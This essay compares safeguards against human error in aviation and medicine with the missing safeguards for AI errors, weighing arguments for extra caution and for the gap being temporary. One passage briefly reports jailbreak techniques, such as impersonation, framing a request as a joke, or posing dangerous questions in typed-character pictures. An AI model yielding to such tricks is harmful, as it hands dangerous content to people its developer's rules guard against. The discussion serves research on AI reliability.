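# Safeguards built for human error and the missing counterparts for machine error

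## How four common safeguards against human error work

A safeguard is a rule, procedure or device that prevents an error, catches it or limits its harm. Aviation and medicine have accumulated many safeguards against human error over the past century, and most of them address a particular kind of human mistake. Machines that take over parts of the same work, including AI systems, often go wrong in other ways, and few safeguards against their errors are as well established. How much this gap matters depends partly on how the human safeguards work and what must be true of people for them to work.

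In engineering, a failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong that has a recognisable cause or form, such as a pilot nodding off at 4 a.m. or a nurse skipping a step after an interruption. The raw error rate is the share of cases that a person or machine gets wrong before any safeguard acts. The residual error rate is the share still wrong afterwards. If a clerk mistypes four invoices in a hundred and a colleague catches three of them, the raw rate is 4 per cent and the residual rate is 1 per cent. Limits on working hours lower the raw rate by keeping people out of conditions in which they make mistakes. Having a colleague check the work lowers only the residual rate.

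### Fatigue rules for airline pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its current limits on airline pilots' hours in January 2012. An earlier attempt failed in the 1990s, largely because airlines objected to the cost, according to *Regulating Rest* (Werfelman, 2012). The preamble to the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) explains that tired pilots react late, lose track of their situation, reason badly and underrate risk. The FAA thought reduced alertness at take-off and landing was perhaps a more important danger than falling asleep in the cockpit. Fatigued crews have lined up with the wrong runway and landed without clearance.

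Several causes feed fatigue, and the rule turns the main ones into numbers. Time of day comes first. Other things being equal, people are most tired between about 2 and 6 a.m., which sleep researchers call the window of circadian low. Regular night workers adapt to it only in part, and lose the adaptation after a few days off. The rule therefore caps the flight duty period, which runs from the moment a pilot must report for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight, and sets the cap according to the starting hour. The eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, in the online edition of the federal regulations, still carried the 2012 figures in June 2026. Some of its rows, in hours:

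| Scheduled start | 1 flight | 4 flights | 7 or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 11:00 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 | 9 | 9 |

A pilot who has crossed many time zones and not yet adjusted uses the time at the last place he or she was adjusted to, and loses another half hour. The columns reflect workload, since every extra flight adds a take-off and a landing. The FAA had less evidence for this part. In its studies, pilots reported feeling more tired after more flights, but none of the studies measured their performance, so the FAA never lowers the cap for a second flight. The first cut comes at the third, fourth or fifth flight, depending on the starting hour, except that for starts between midnight and 4 a.m. the cap stays at nine hours for any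 number of flights.

The FAA limits pilots' flying time separately from their time on duty. Studies of accidents across the national workforce had found that the risk in the twelfth hour of a shift was more than double the risk in the eighth. The FAA therefore allows nine hours of flying for pilots who report between 5 a.m. and 7:59 p.m., and eight for everyone else. Airlines called this limit redundant because flying time already counts towards the duty period. The FAA replied that a pilot who flies for five hours and waits four in an airport has spent the same nine hours on duty as one who flies for eight and waits one, so under a cap on duty time alone, both would count as equally tired.

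Time awake also matters, because a pilot may have been up for hours before reporting. One pilots' union cited a study in which people awake for 17 hours performed like people who were legally drunk, and asked for a 13-hour limit on duty periods. The FAA allowed 14 hours for morning starts with one or two flights, reasoning that these shifts follow a full night's sleep and include at most nine hours of flying.

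The last of these causes is sleep debt, the difference between how much a person has slept over several days and how much they would have slept at eight hours a night. To limit it, the rule requires pilots to have ten consecutive hours off before a duty period, including an opportunity for eight uninterrupted hours of sleep, and 30 consecutive hours free every week. The advisory committee of pilots, airlines and scientists arrived at ten hours by allowing eight for sleep, half an hour at each end for travel, and another half hour at each end for eating, washing and similar tasks.

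Night work builds up sleep debt faster because daytime sleep is less restorative. In a computer model of alertness, performance deteriorated substantially after a third consecutive night, so the rule limits most pilots to three duty periods in a row that run into the circadian low. It allows five if the airline provides at least two hours of rest in a proper sleeping place during each night's duty. In the model, five nights with that rest were safer than three without it.

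### Duty-hour limits for resident physicians

Residents are medical graduates who train in a hospital for three to seven years while treating its patients. Like pilots, they make errors when they are tired, but the limits on their hours are very different. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), the private body that accredits US residency programmes, introduced common limits in July 2003. Residents could work up to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, with one day in seven free. They could stay on continuous duty for 24 hours, plus up to six more for handing over patients and attending teaching, and were to have ten hours off between duty periods. They could work overnight in the hospital no more than every third night, on average. In a report on the first year, ACGME said it had set the weekly limit to reduce chronic sleep loss and the daily limit to reduce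 acute sleep loss.

The 2011 revision kept the 80-hour limit but shortened the maximum shift, especially for first-year residents, who could now work no more than 16 hours at a stretch. More senior residents could still work 24 hours, plus up to four more solely to hand over patients. Many programmes had been treating the earlier allowance as a 30-hour shift, sometimes assigning residents patients who were effectively new to them. Residents below the final years now had to have at least eight hours off between shifts, with ten recommended, and those in the middle years had to have 14 hours off after a 24-hour duty. Nobody could work more than six night shifts in a row.

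The limit is 24 hours for a resident and 14 for a pilot. The task force that revised the residents' rules, whose reasoning ACGME (2011) published, weighed the safety of patients today against the safety of the patients whom residents will later treat unsupervised. Long shifts let a trainee follow one illness from admission through treatment. They also mean fewer handovers, at which information can get lost. The task force had found no significant differences in patient outcomes in studies of tired senior residents, and it feared that a rigid limit would force residents to choose between breaking the rules and leaving a dying patient. So it let residents stay on with a single patient in unusual circumstances, provided that they handed over all their other patients and gave the programme director their reasons in writing.

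The task force weighed naps in the same way. In 2008 the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, had recommended that any shift beyond 16 hours include five protected hours of sleep. The task force declined to require this because long naps can leave people groggy, and because interns in one study didn't nap even when their patients were covered, since they wanted to look after the patients themselves. The 2011 rules strongly recommend napping after 16 hours of duty but don't require it.

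These numbers are therefore less fixed than they look. The FAA set the limit on consecutive nights of work at three without a break, the Institute of Medicine at four and the ACGME at six, although the human body clock is the same in each case. The ACGME task force conceded that no study had identified a particular number of nights at which a further limit was warranted. Lark, Airhart and colleagues report in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements* that the ACGME withdrew the 16-hour limit for first-year residents in 2017, partly because of two noninferiority trials. A noninferiority trial tests whether one arrangement is worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance.

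### Second readers

Even rested people miss things. In breast screening, a radiologist looks through thousands of X-ray images. About six in a thousand show a cancer that screening will find, and the signs can be faint. A radiologist who overlooks a shadow doesn't know it, so nothing in their behaviour warns anyone. The usual remedy is a second reader, a person or system that judges the same case and can catch what the first reader missed.

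In Norway's national breast screening programme, two radiologists interpret every examination, each without knowing the other's opinion. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1, for normal, to 5, for a high suspicion of cancer. If both radiologists give both breasts a 1, the woman gets a negative result. If either gives a score of 2 or more, they hold a consensus discussion to decide whether to call her back for further tests. If they cannot agree, they consult a third radiologist.

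The blinding matters because people lean on opinions they have already heard. A second radiologist who knows that a trusted colleague found nothing may look less carefully and add little. When the earlier opinion comes from a machine, researchers call this automation bias. People tend to accept the machine's output even when their own judgment or other evidence should have led them to correct it.

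The discussion limits false alarms. If either reader alone could send a woman for further tests, the programme would catch more cancers, but it would also add one reader's false alarms to the other's. Two readers who each independently flag 5 per cent of healthy women by mistake would together flag nearly 10 per cent. Studies have found that double reading calls back a larger share of women than single reading when there is no consensus meeting or arbitration, and a smaller share when there is.

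Martiniussen and colleagues analysed the records of 487,118 Norwegian women. Radiologists discussed about one in ten of the examinations, dismissed some 60 per cent of those and called back the rest, 19,780 women, of whom 3,024 had cancer. In 697 of these cancers, or 23 per cent, one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal. A single reader would presumably have missed about half of the 697. But another 117 women developed cancer within two years of a consensus decision to dismiss their images, so radiologists may sometimes drop a correct suspicion after discussion.

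How much a second reader helps depends on how much the two readers' errors overlap. Errors are independent when one reader's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. If each reader misses one cancer in eight and the misses are independent, both will miss only one cancer in 64. If they miss exactly the same cancers, they still miss one in eight together, so the second reader adds nothing. When both readers get a case wrong, called a shared error, they don't discuss it because neither has raised a doubt.

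### Checklists

Checklists guard against skipping a step that the person knows well. Someone carrying out a long procedure holds the next steps in memory, and an interruption, an unexpected problem or haste can make them forget one. People most easily forget steps that nothing in the situation prompts, or that come after the main goal has been reached, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. Experience offers limited protection, because experts run through familiar sequences with little conscious attention and may resume at the wrong place after an interruption.

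The pilot's checklist dates from a crash caused by a missed step. On 30 October 1935, the US Army was testing the Boeing Model 299, a new bomber that later entered service as the B-17, at Wright Field in Ohio. The aircraft climbed steeply after take-off, stalled and fell, killing two of the crew. The engines and airframe were sound, but the crew had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked, and they could not control the bomber's pitch once airborne. The pilot was one of the Army's most experienced test pilots, so more training seemed unlikely to prevent similar crashes. Army pilots instead wrote short lists of what to do and check at each stage of a flight, from before take-off to after landing.

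A checklist reduces reliance on memory. It is written for pilots who already know how to fly, since a list that taught them would be too long to use. Airline crews commonly complete the steps from memory and then use the list to confirm them. One pilot reads each item aloud, and the other looks at the switch or gauge and reports its actual state. In an emergency, they may instead read each step before doing it. Either way, the list makes the crew stop at a fixed point, and it works only if they really look at what they are checking.

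Surgeons took up the idea much later. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008, with 19 items spread over three pauses. At the "sign in", before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation, the site and consent, and checks for allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. At the "time out", before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The team then confirms the patient, site and operation aloud again, discusses what might go wrong, and checks that any antibiotic needed was given within the past hour. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that the instrument, sponge and needle counts are right and that specimens are labelled correctly, and the team reviews what the patient will need in recovery.

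The pauses work largely because each comes when a mistake is still fairly easy to correct. A patient who is awake can say which knee hurts, a surgeon who has not yet cut can change sides, and a sponge missing from the count is easier to retrieve in the operating room than a week later. The introductions may also make it easier for people to speak up when they notice something wrong, because they have already spoken once.

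### Four assumptions

These safeguards all rely on facts about people that the designers rarely had to defend. One is that an observer can track the cause of error from outside. Regulators can't measure tiredness directly, but it follows hours on duty closely enough that they can limit those hours instead. When the FAA tried to judge fatigue without counting hours, it proposed that airlines assess their pilots for fatigue and that staff report colleagues who seemed too tired to fly. It dropped both ideas, conceding that no objective standard for measuring fatigue existed. Besides the limits on hours, the remaining check is that crew members must declare themselves fit before each flight. One pilots' association objected that fatigue impairs the very judgment needed to notice it. The FAA replied that training would make pilots better at assessing themselves. That seems a weak answer, and the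 safeguard depends mostly on the fixed hours.

The rules also depend on people being similar, because one limit can work for tens of thousands of pilots only if they tire in roughly the same way. A cargo airline argued that some of its pilots slept well by day and did not need the cap on consecutive nights. The FAA accepted that this might be true of some individuals but kept the cap, reasoning that regulations address the majority. An airline that wants to exceed the limits must show, with data from its own operations, that its alternative protects against fatigue at least as well.

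The rule's largest exception, for cargo pilots, had little to do with biology. The FAA left them out because covering them would have cost an estimated $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would have saved at most about $33 million. "A tired pilot is a tired pilot," objected Deborah Hersman, who then chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, in remarks that Werfelman quotes. Human sleep has not changed since regulators began writing hours rules, so what they learned about one generation of pilots holds for the next. A machine's error rate, by contrast, can change after release because its inputs, its users or the system itself changed. Engineers call this drift.

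Second reading depends on the two readers' errors being at least partly independent, and the Norwegian figures allow a rough test. Both radiologists flagged 2,327 of the cancers that screening found, and only one flagged the other 697. If misses were independent, each reader would catch the same share of the cancers the other missed as of those the other caught. The number both missed would then equal the number only the first caught times the number only the second caught, divided by the number both caught. If the 697 were split evenly, that would be 348.5 × 348.5 ÷ 2,327, or about 52, and any uneven split would give fewer.

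735 women developed cancer within two years of a screening in which two radiologists had found none. Most of those tumours were probably invisible or absent at the time. But Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20 to 25 per cent of such cancers could be seen on the earlier images. That would be 147 to 184 of the 735, about three times as many as we would expect if the two radiologists' errors were independent. The comparison is crude, because reviewers who know that a cancer appeared will find it more easily than someone reading the image without that knowledge. Still, it suggests that some images are hard for everybody, and that a second radiologist helps more with lapses of attention than with cancers that radiologists tend not to recognise.

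Finally, checklists require that somebody already knows the correct steps. The crew of the Model 299 knew about the gust lock, and surgeons knew that sponges have to come out. Limits on working hours also depend on existing knowledge, though less obviously, because rest restores a pilot's skill but cannot supply skill the pilot never had. Airlines write checklists for emergencies, but only for those that someone has foreseen and worked through. A crew facing a combination of faults that nobody imagined may have no checklist that fits, and would then have to reason its way out.

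## The case for extra caution while machine safeguards are missing

If machine errors don't fit the assumptions behind hours limits, second readers and checklists, one response is to trust machines with less until suitable safeguards exist. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make a short case for this in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Schneier, a computer-security specialist, and Sanders, a data scientist, write mainly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They worry more about how strange these models' mistakes are than about how frequent or serious they are.

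In their account, human errors are fairly easy to anticipate. People make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know". These patterns help people prevent or catch errors. An employer can keep people away from tasks beyond their training, a supervisor who finds one mistake can recheck the rest of that person's work, a regulator can limit working hours, and a worker who admits ignorance can ask a colleague.

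Unlike people, language models make errors at seemingly random points across all subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats, and its answers sound equally confident in both cases. A company that wants to use a model for a business problem therefore needs to be sure that the model handles basic concepts such as money correctly, even if it has correctly analyzed what makes a product profitable. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people should confine AI to decisions that suit its abilities, and that researchers need to invent new systems for correcting its mistakes.

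### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the reasoning might run as follows:

1. Safeguards against human error work because human errors have certain regularities, such as clustering, a link to fatigue and admitted ignorance. (Empirical.)
2. The errors of current AI systems often lack these regularities. (Empirical.)
3. Existing safeguards will therefore catch a smaller share of machine errors than of human errors. (An inference from 1 and 2, but also empirical, since researchers can test it directly.)
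4. Few safeguards designed for machine errors have a comparable record. (Empirical.)
5. Where errors can do serious harm, people should rely less on a worker, human or machine, whose errors are more likely to slip through. (A value judgement.)
6. So for as long as premise 4 holds, people should use AI more cautiously than its raw error rate alone would justify. (The conclusion.)

Suppose a clerk and a program each get four invoices in a hundred wrong. A colleague who knows the mistakes clerks usually make catches three of the clerk's four errors but only one of the program's. After this check, 1 per cent of the clerk's invoices are still wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the program's.

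Aviation's history gives the argument some support, because many pilots died while their safeguards lagged behind their machines. Missy Cummings, who now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, flew US Navy fighters when computers were taking over the controls. She says in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that during the three years she flew F-18s, one person a month died on average, always because of some problem between human and machine. She thinks the designers of today's automated systems are ignoring what aviation learned from those deaths.

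Premise 3 does not clearly follow from premise 2. Strange errors can be easy to spot. For example, anyone would notice the mistake if a program said that a cabbage might eat a goat. A program that misses different tumours from a radiologist could also be a better second reader than another radiologist, because their errors would overlap less. Strange errors mainly weaken safeguards that depend on knowing where errors will occur, such as limits on working hours or extra checks on difficult cases. Premise 3 may well hold for those safeguards but not for second reading.

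As one remedy, Schneier and Sanders propose penalising models more heavily for unintelligible mistakes than for ordinary ones. Developers could do this with methods similar to those they already use to train models on human ratings, which reward the answers that people approve of. The resulting model would be easier to anticipate, but it would also be more likely to make the same mistakes as the person checking it.

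Schneier and Sanders also list several exceptions to Premise 2. A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer from a model, which researchers call prompt sensitivity, but pollsters see a similar effect when they rephrase questions for people. Models tend to produce words that were common in their training data, such as "America" even when the question is about somewhere more exotic. People likewise often go with whatever comes to mind first, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Some models, perhaps like people, retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle, and developers have already reduced this problem with further training. Some of the tricks for getting a model to break its developer's rules would also work on a person, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that the request is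 a joke. But one group of researchers got a model to answer dangerous questions by posing them in pictures made of typed characters, which wouldn't work on a person.

These concessions narrow the argument, because safeguards built for people may also work where a machine errs as people do. Schneier and Sanders were also describing the models of January 2025, so premise 2 needs to be tested again on newer ones. But Cummings was still making a related complaint in September 2026. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and she thinks that doctors, transport companies and armed forces underestimate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer.

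### High-reliability organisations

Checklists and hours rules can't cover errors that nobody has seen yet. For these, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich turned to research on human organisations. His paper *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) starts from a dispute about whether disasters are avoidable. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Charles Perrow argued that sufficiently complex systems will inevitably have catastrophic accidents. In the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, she and two colleagues at Berkeley began studying nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. These became known as high-reliability organisations because they run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised what such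 organisations do in five practices.

The best known is preoccupation with failure. Staff assume that the system can fail in ways they have never observed. They can't learn from disasters that haven't happened, so they study every anomaly and near miss. If a long time passes without one, they suspect that they have stopped looking hard enough. Another is reluctance to simplify, which keeps staff from settling on the first explanation of an event. Organizations encourage this by hiring people with unusual training, rotating jobs and having colleagues challenge one another's conclusions.

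Sensitivity to operations means that a small group always knows what the system is doing and keeps checking whether the known inputs explain the system's behaviour. Commitment to resilience means practising responses to surprises, so that teams become good at combining familiar procedures in new ways. The remaining practice, which Weick and his colleagues called under-specification of structures, means that the people who know most about a decision make it, whatever their rank, and that anyone can raise an alarm and stop work.

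Dietterich wants people and AI systems to work together, with the AI system watching for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour, the human team's behaviour and its surroundings. Developers should combine several different models, so that a critical error in any one of them is less likely to decide the outcome. A system should also track what it and its operators are good at, so that it can pass a problem to the right person, which would make up for its not saying "I don't know".

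Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people wanted on arrest warrants, but the software also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91 per cent of its alerts were wrong. Dietterich thinks this could be manageable at a public event, where officers can check every alert before acting on it. But an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check the same alert from her body camera, even if the software and its error rate are identical.

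It is less clear that companies working with AI can become organisations of this kind. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the organisations in the original studies worked under unusually easy conditions. The original researchers had themselves described "relatively stable technical processes" that staff understood almost completely. Air traffic control, for example, had hardly changed in 30 years. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that NASA had not fully resolved.

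An AI system that its developer replaces every few months looks more like the Shuttle. Near misses would still be worth studying, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) repeats Dietterich's call, made eight years earlier, for AI users to set up channels for reporting them. But if a new version behaves differently, some of what staff learned from the old version's near misses will no longer apply.

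### Whether safeguards can catch up

The argument for caution therefore has two versions. In the weaker version, the lack of safeguards is temporary, and extra caution is needed only until they have been built and have a track record. Schneier and Sanders appear to hold this view, since they ask researchers to build the missing safeguards. In the stronger version, safeguards may never stabilize, because each new model errs in new ways and people will always be adapting to the previous one.

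When Schneier reposted the essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, a reader named Ray Dillinger made the stronger version of the argument. He wrote that models trained two years apart make different mistakes in different proportions, so anyone adapting to the current ones is aiming at "a moving target". He said he had seen programs for detecting AI-generated material that were obsolete on release because they detected the output of an older kind of AI.

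In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic program and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for another patient and gets a different one. The program may have improved on such cases or become worse, and she can't tell which. Hatherley calls this update opacity. People who work with a program gradually learn when to trust it, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. He cites experiments in which people and programs working together did much worse after an update, and recovered only as the people relearned how the program behaved.

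Hatherley finds none of the possible remedies fully satisfactory. Developers could publish a list of changes with every update, but a doctor couldn't tell from general information which diagnosis to believe. They could also aim for a high compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version was right about 900 patients and the new one is right about 870 of those, the score is 870 ÷ 900, or about 97 per cent. But updates with higher scores tend to improve the program less overall. For high-stakes decisions, Hatherley often prefers programs simple enough for their users to follow. He leaves open whether someone will find a better solution.

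Human experts change their minds too, but Hatherley argues that a colleague can explain why she now thinks differently, that small changes in what she knows rarely alter her judgement much, and that a single program can affect millions of decisions at once. The point about explanations is weaker for language models, which can justify an answer at any length, although Schneier and Sanders warn that the justification may be plausible but made up.

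The pace of change also supports the stronger version. The FAA could spend more than a decade on its limits for pilots because human sleep wasn't changing. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, 2026) warns that a tool introduced in the first week of a university semester may behave differently by the fourteenth.

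The evidence on whether new models err in new ways is mixed. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared small models with their successors and found that the newer ones failed on some questions the older ones had answered correctly. No single warning sign consistently predicted which questions these would be. By contrast, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that failures fell from 41.7 per cent of conversations to under 10 per cent in newer models, while the mix of failure types stayed largely the same.

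A small experiment suggests that some safeguards can outlast the model they were written for. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, uses AI agents to edit a private collection of documents, and adds a rule or an automatic check whenever they make a mistake that could recur. He replayed five old mistakes on a recent model, with and without the fixes. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the mistake didn't occur even without the fix. The fourth mistake, leaving out-of-date counts in the documentation, came back when he removed the check, but the check stopped it every time. He ran each condition only three times, so this is weak evidence. But counts go out of date because the files change, whichever model is editing them. A safeguard aimed at a problem in the task may last much longer than one aimed at a particular model's habits, and the stronger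 version of the argument doesn't account for this.

### What extra caution means in practice

The most direct precaution is to limit what AI is used for. Schneier and Sanders point out that people who make random, incomprehensible mistakes don't usually get decision-making jobs, and the two would treat AI the same way. Cummings would keep language models out of weapons control and nuclear reactors altogether. Such limits can loosen as evidence comes in. California, for example, long barred heavy driverless trucks from its public roads, and the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) sets out a proposal to allow them.

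A stricter error standard requires a machine to make fewer errors, before any checks, than the person it replaces, to make up for those that later checks will miss. The public also tends to treat deaths caused by driverless cars differently from deaths caused by human drivers, as Schneier noted in the December 2025 blog post *AI vs. Human Drivers*, but that tendency has a different basis. Missing safeguards justify a stricter standard only where people's errors would have been caught. Nobody reviews a driver's decision to turn left before the car moves, so the argument is weaker for driving than for a hospital with second readers.

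Slower release gives testers more time to find errors before users do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 outside testers still depended on AI companies to grant them access voluntarily, and complained of short testing windows. The weaker version of the argument is that delay gives people time to build safeguards. The stronger version is that longer gaps between models are valuable in themselves, because people can learn one model's errors before the next arrives. In either case, if a new model makes fewer errors, delaying it keeps people from benefiting from the improvement.

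Mandatory human review is probably the most familiar of these measures, but human reviewers are among the existing safeguards that premise 3 gives reason to doubt. They expect mistakes to come with hesitation, and automation bias inclines them to accept a confident answer. Their attention also fades. Cummings and her colleagues measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving and found that it dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even though the people were doing the driving. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, yet Futurium's *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* describes how attorneys at Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading law firm, filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had made up. Looking up each case would have exposed the error in minutes. A rule that requires this lookup is likely to catch more errors than one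 that only requires a lawyer to read the brief.

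## The case that the gap is temporary

Being cautious until machine safeguards exist only makes sense if someone will build them. Some writers are fairly confident of this. New technologies have often hurt people for years before anyone worked out how to make them safe, so a shortage of safeguards against machine errors is unsurprising at this stage. It may also end sooner than earlier shortages did, because engineers can record what a machine does, rerun its mistakes and correct every copy at once.

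Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the main published proponents of this view, which they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control. They point out that companies in the steamboat, mining, meatpacking and early aviation industries competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents and customers couldn't easily judge the risks. The companies stopped competing this way once regulators made them bear those costs.

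Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions to have time, because in their account AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because complicated models are hard to test under all the conditions they will meet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some harms will come as a surprise, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that institutions will have to react nimbly instead of trying to prevent all harm. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

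Adoption may be faster for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. The survey's sponsor sells tools for controlling agents, and many of those agents may have been doing harmless work. But employees who can start using a system without asking anyone won't necessarily wait for safeguards.

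### How long the rules on pilots' hours took

The limits on airline pilots' hours are an example of a safeguard that eventually caught up. In 1931 the US Commerce Department capped pilots' flying at 110 hours a month. Airlines wanted 140, while Dave Behncke, the founder of the pilots' union, wanted 85. After three years of lobbying, the National Labor Board sided with Behncke, according to Freeze's *ALPA Fights Pilot Fatigue*, a history published by the union. Congress wrote the 85-hour limit into law in 1938. That figure came out of a labour dispute, decades before most of the research on sleep and fatigue. In 1942, when the war had made pilots scarce, the government raised the limit to 30 hours a week.

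The FAA's *Flight Crewmember Duty Period Limitations, Flight Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (1995) describes the rules as virtually unchanged over the 30 years before 1983. Officials tried to amend the limits, and Freeze counts 30 proposals between 1946 and 1982. The FAA blamed its failures on the complexity of the rules and the economic interests at stake. By 1983 officials had written thousands of pages interpreting the rules for larger airlines, but those airlines still sometimes got them wrong.

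The FAA also wrote in 1995 that nobody had presented a safety reason for changing the rules during those 30 years. That is hard to reconcile with the preamble to its 2012 rule, where the FAA notes that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made its first aviation safety recommendations in 1972 and that they concerned fatigue.

In 1983 the FAA brought pilots, airlines and other interested groups together to negotiate. They met for 16 days without agreeing on a proposal, but narrowed their differences enough for the FAA to issue a rule in 1985. The rule covered domestic airlines, commuter flights and air taxis, and left the limits for international and charter flights unchanged.

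NASA began a research programme on pilot fatigue in 1980 at Congress's request, and its studies in aircraft and simulators confirmed that existing schedules made pilots lose enough sleep to impair their performance. In 1989 accident investigators urged the government to update its limits on working hours to reflect the latest research. Then, in August 1993, a DC-8 freighter crashed on approach to Guantanamo Bay, seriously injuring all three crew members. The investigators listed the crew's fatigue among the probable causes.

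In December 1995 the FAA proposed a single set of limits for every kind of airline. Two-pilot crews could be on duty for up to 14 hours, including up to ten hours of flying, and would then get ten hours' rest. The FAA presented this as a preventive measure, based on extensive data about fatigue and not on particular accidents. The proposal received more than 2,000 comments. Many industry associations replied that the FAA lacked the safety data to justify the change and that it would cost too much. Pilots' unions thought the proposal would improve safety but objected that it let them fly for longer and made no special allowance for disrupted body clocks.

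The most bitter argument was about pilots on call. The FAA asked an advisory committee to settle it in 1998, but the committee couldn't agree either. The proposal remained unfinished until November 2009, when the FAA withdrew it in *Flight Crewmember Duty Period Limitations, Flight Time Limitations and Rest Requirements; Withdrawal* as outdated and too contentious to adopt as it stood.

By then the FAA was already working on a replacement. On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight had crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. FlightGlobal reported at the time that signs the pilots may have been tired had made reform more urgent. The FAA set up a committee of pilots, airlines and scientists in June 2009. In August 2010 Congress gave the agency 180 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it.

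The airlines objected much as they had 15 years earlier. Lacagnina (2011) reports in *New Proposal, Old Resistance* that their largest trade group called on the FAA to withdraw the proposal, saying it went well beyond the science and would cost about 15 times the FAA's estimate of $1.3 billion. The difference this time, in Lacagnina's view, was the pressure from Congress. The FAA softened several provisions, published the final rule in January 2012 and put it into effect in January 2014, almost 42 years after the investigators' first recommendations.

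Investigators had linked fatigue to earlier accidents more firmly than to Colgan. One was Guantanamo Bay. They also concluded that fatigue had probably contributed to a crash that killed 13 people at Kirksville, Missouri, in October 2004. Neither accident led to a new rule, but Colgan did, even though investigators never named fatigue as a cause of that crash. The death toll and congressional attention seem to have mattered more than the strength of the evidence.

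### The cargo exemption

The 2012 rule still left out cargo pilots, because the FAA had estimated that covering them would cost $306 million, far more than the benefit. A pilots' union sued. While preparing the government's defence, the FAA found errors in its cost figures and asked the court to pause the lawsuit while it corrected them. The corrected analysis, which the Federal Register (2014) summarises, made the exemption look more justified, and the FAA kept it. The agency now estimated that covering cargo flights would cost about $452 million and bring benefits of about $3 million, or $10 million on more generous assumptions.

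The unions argued that the FAA wasn't entitled to weigh costs against benefits. Congress had told it to base the limits on the best available science and to consider 12 listed factors, which did not include cost. The FAA replied that the list ended by allowing it to consider any other matters it thought appropriate. It applied the comparison less strictly to passenger flights. Its main estimate of the passenger rule's benefits was $376 million, slightly less than the cost of $390 million, but it argued that benefits it couldn't quantify made up the difference.

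A union official objected in 2019 that the cargo analysis counted only the aircraft, the crew and the freight, though a cargo plane can also crash into a city. Freeze adds that Canada's new limits, published in 2018, do cover cargo pilots. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill to end the American exemption in 2012 and again in 2019. Here, safeguards eventually covered some of the people exposed to an error but not others, and that outcome didn't require anyone to dispute the science.

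### Fifty older safeguards

Safeguards may nearly always start small. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older arrangements that let someone refuse, check or stop a decision, including the referee, quarantine, the product recall and the cord that any Toyota assembly-line worker can pull to stop production. They report that almost every one began as a single rule at a single point, which one party adopted without waiting for the others. Bank supervision is one of their better examples. Before legislation was introduced, New York's banks supervised one another by agreement, through their clearing house. When there were rumours about a member, the clearing house inspected it, and could suspend or expel a bank that did badly.

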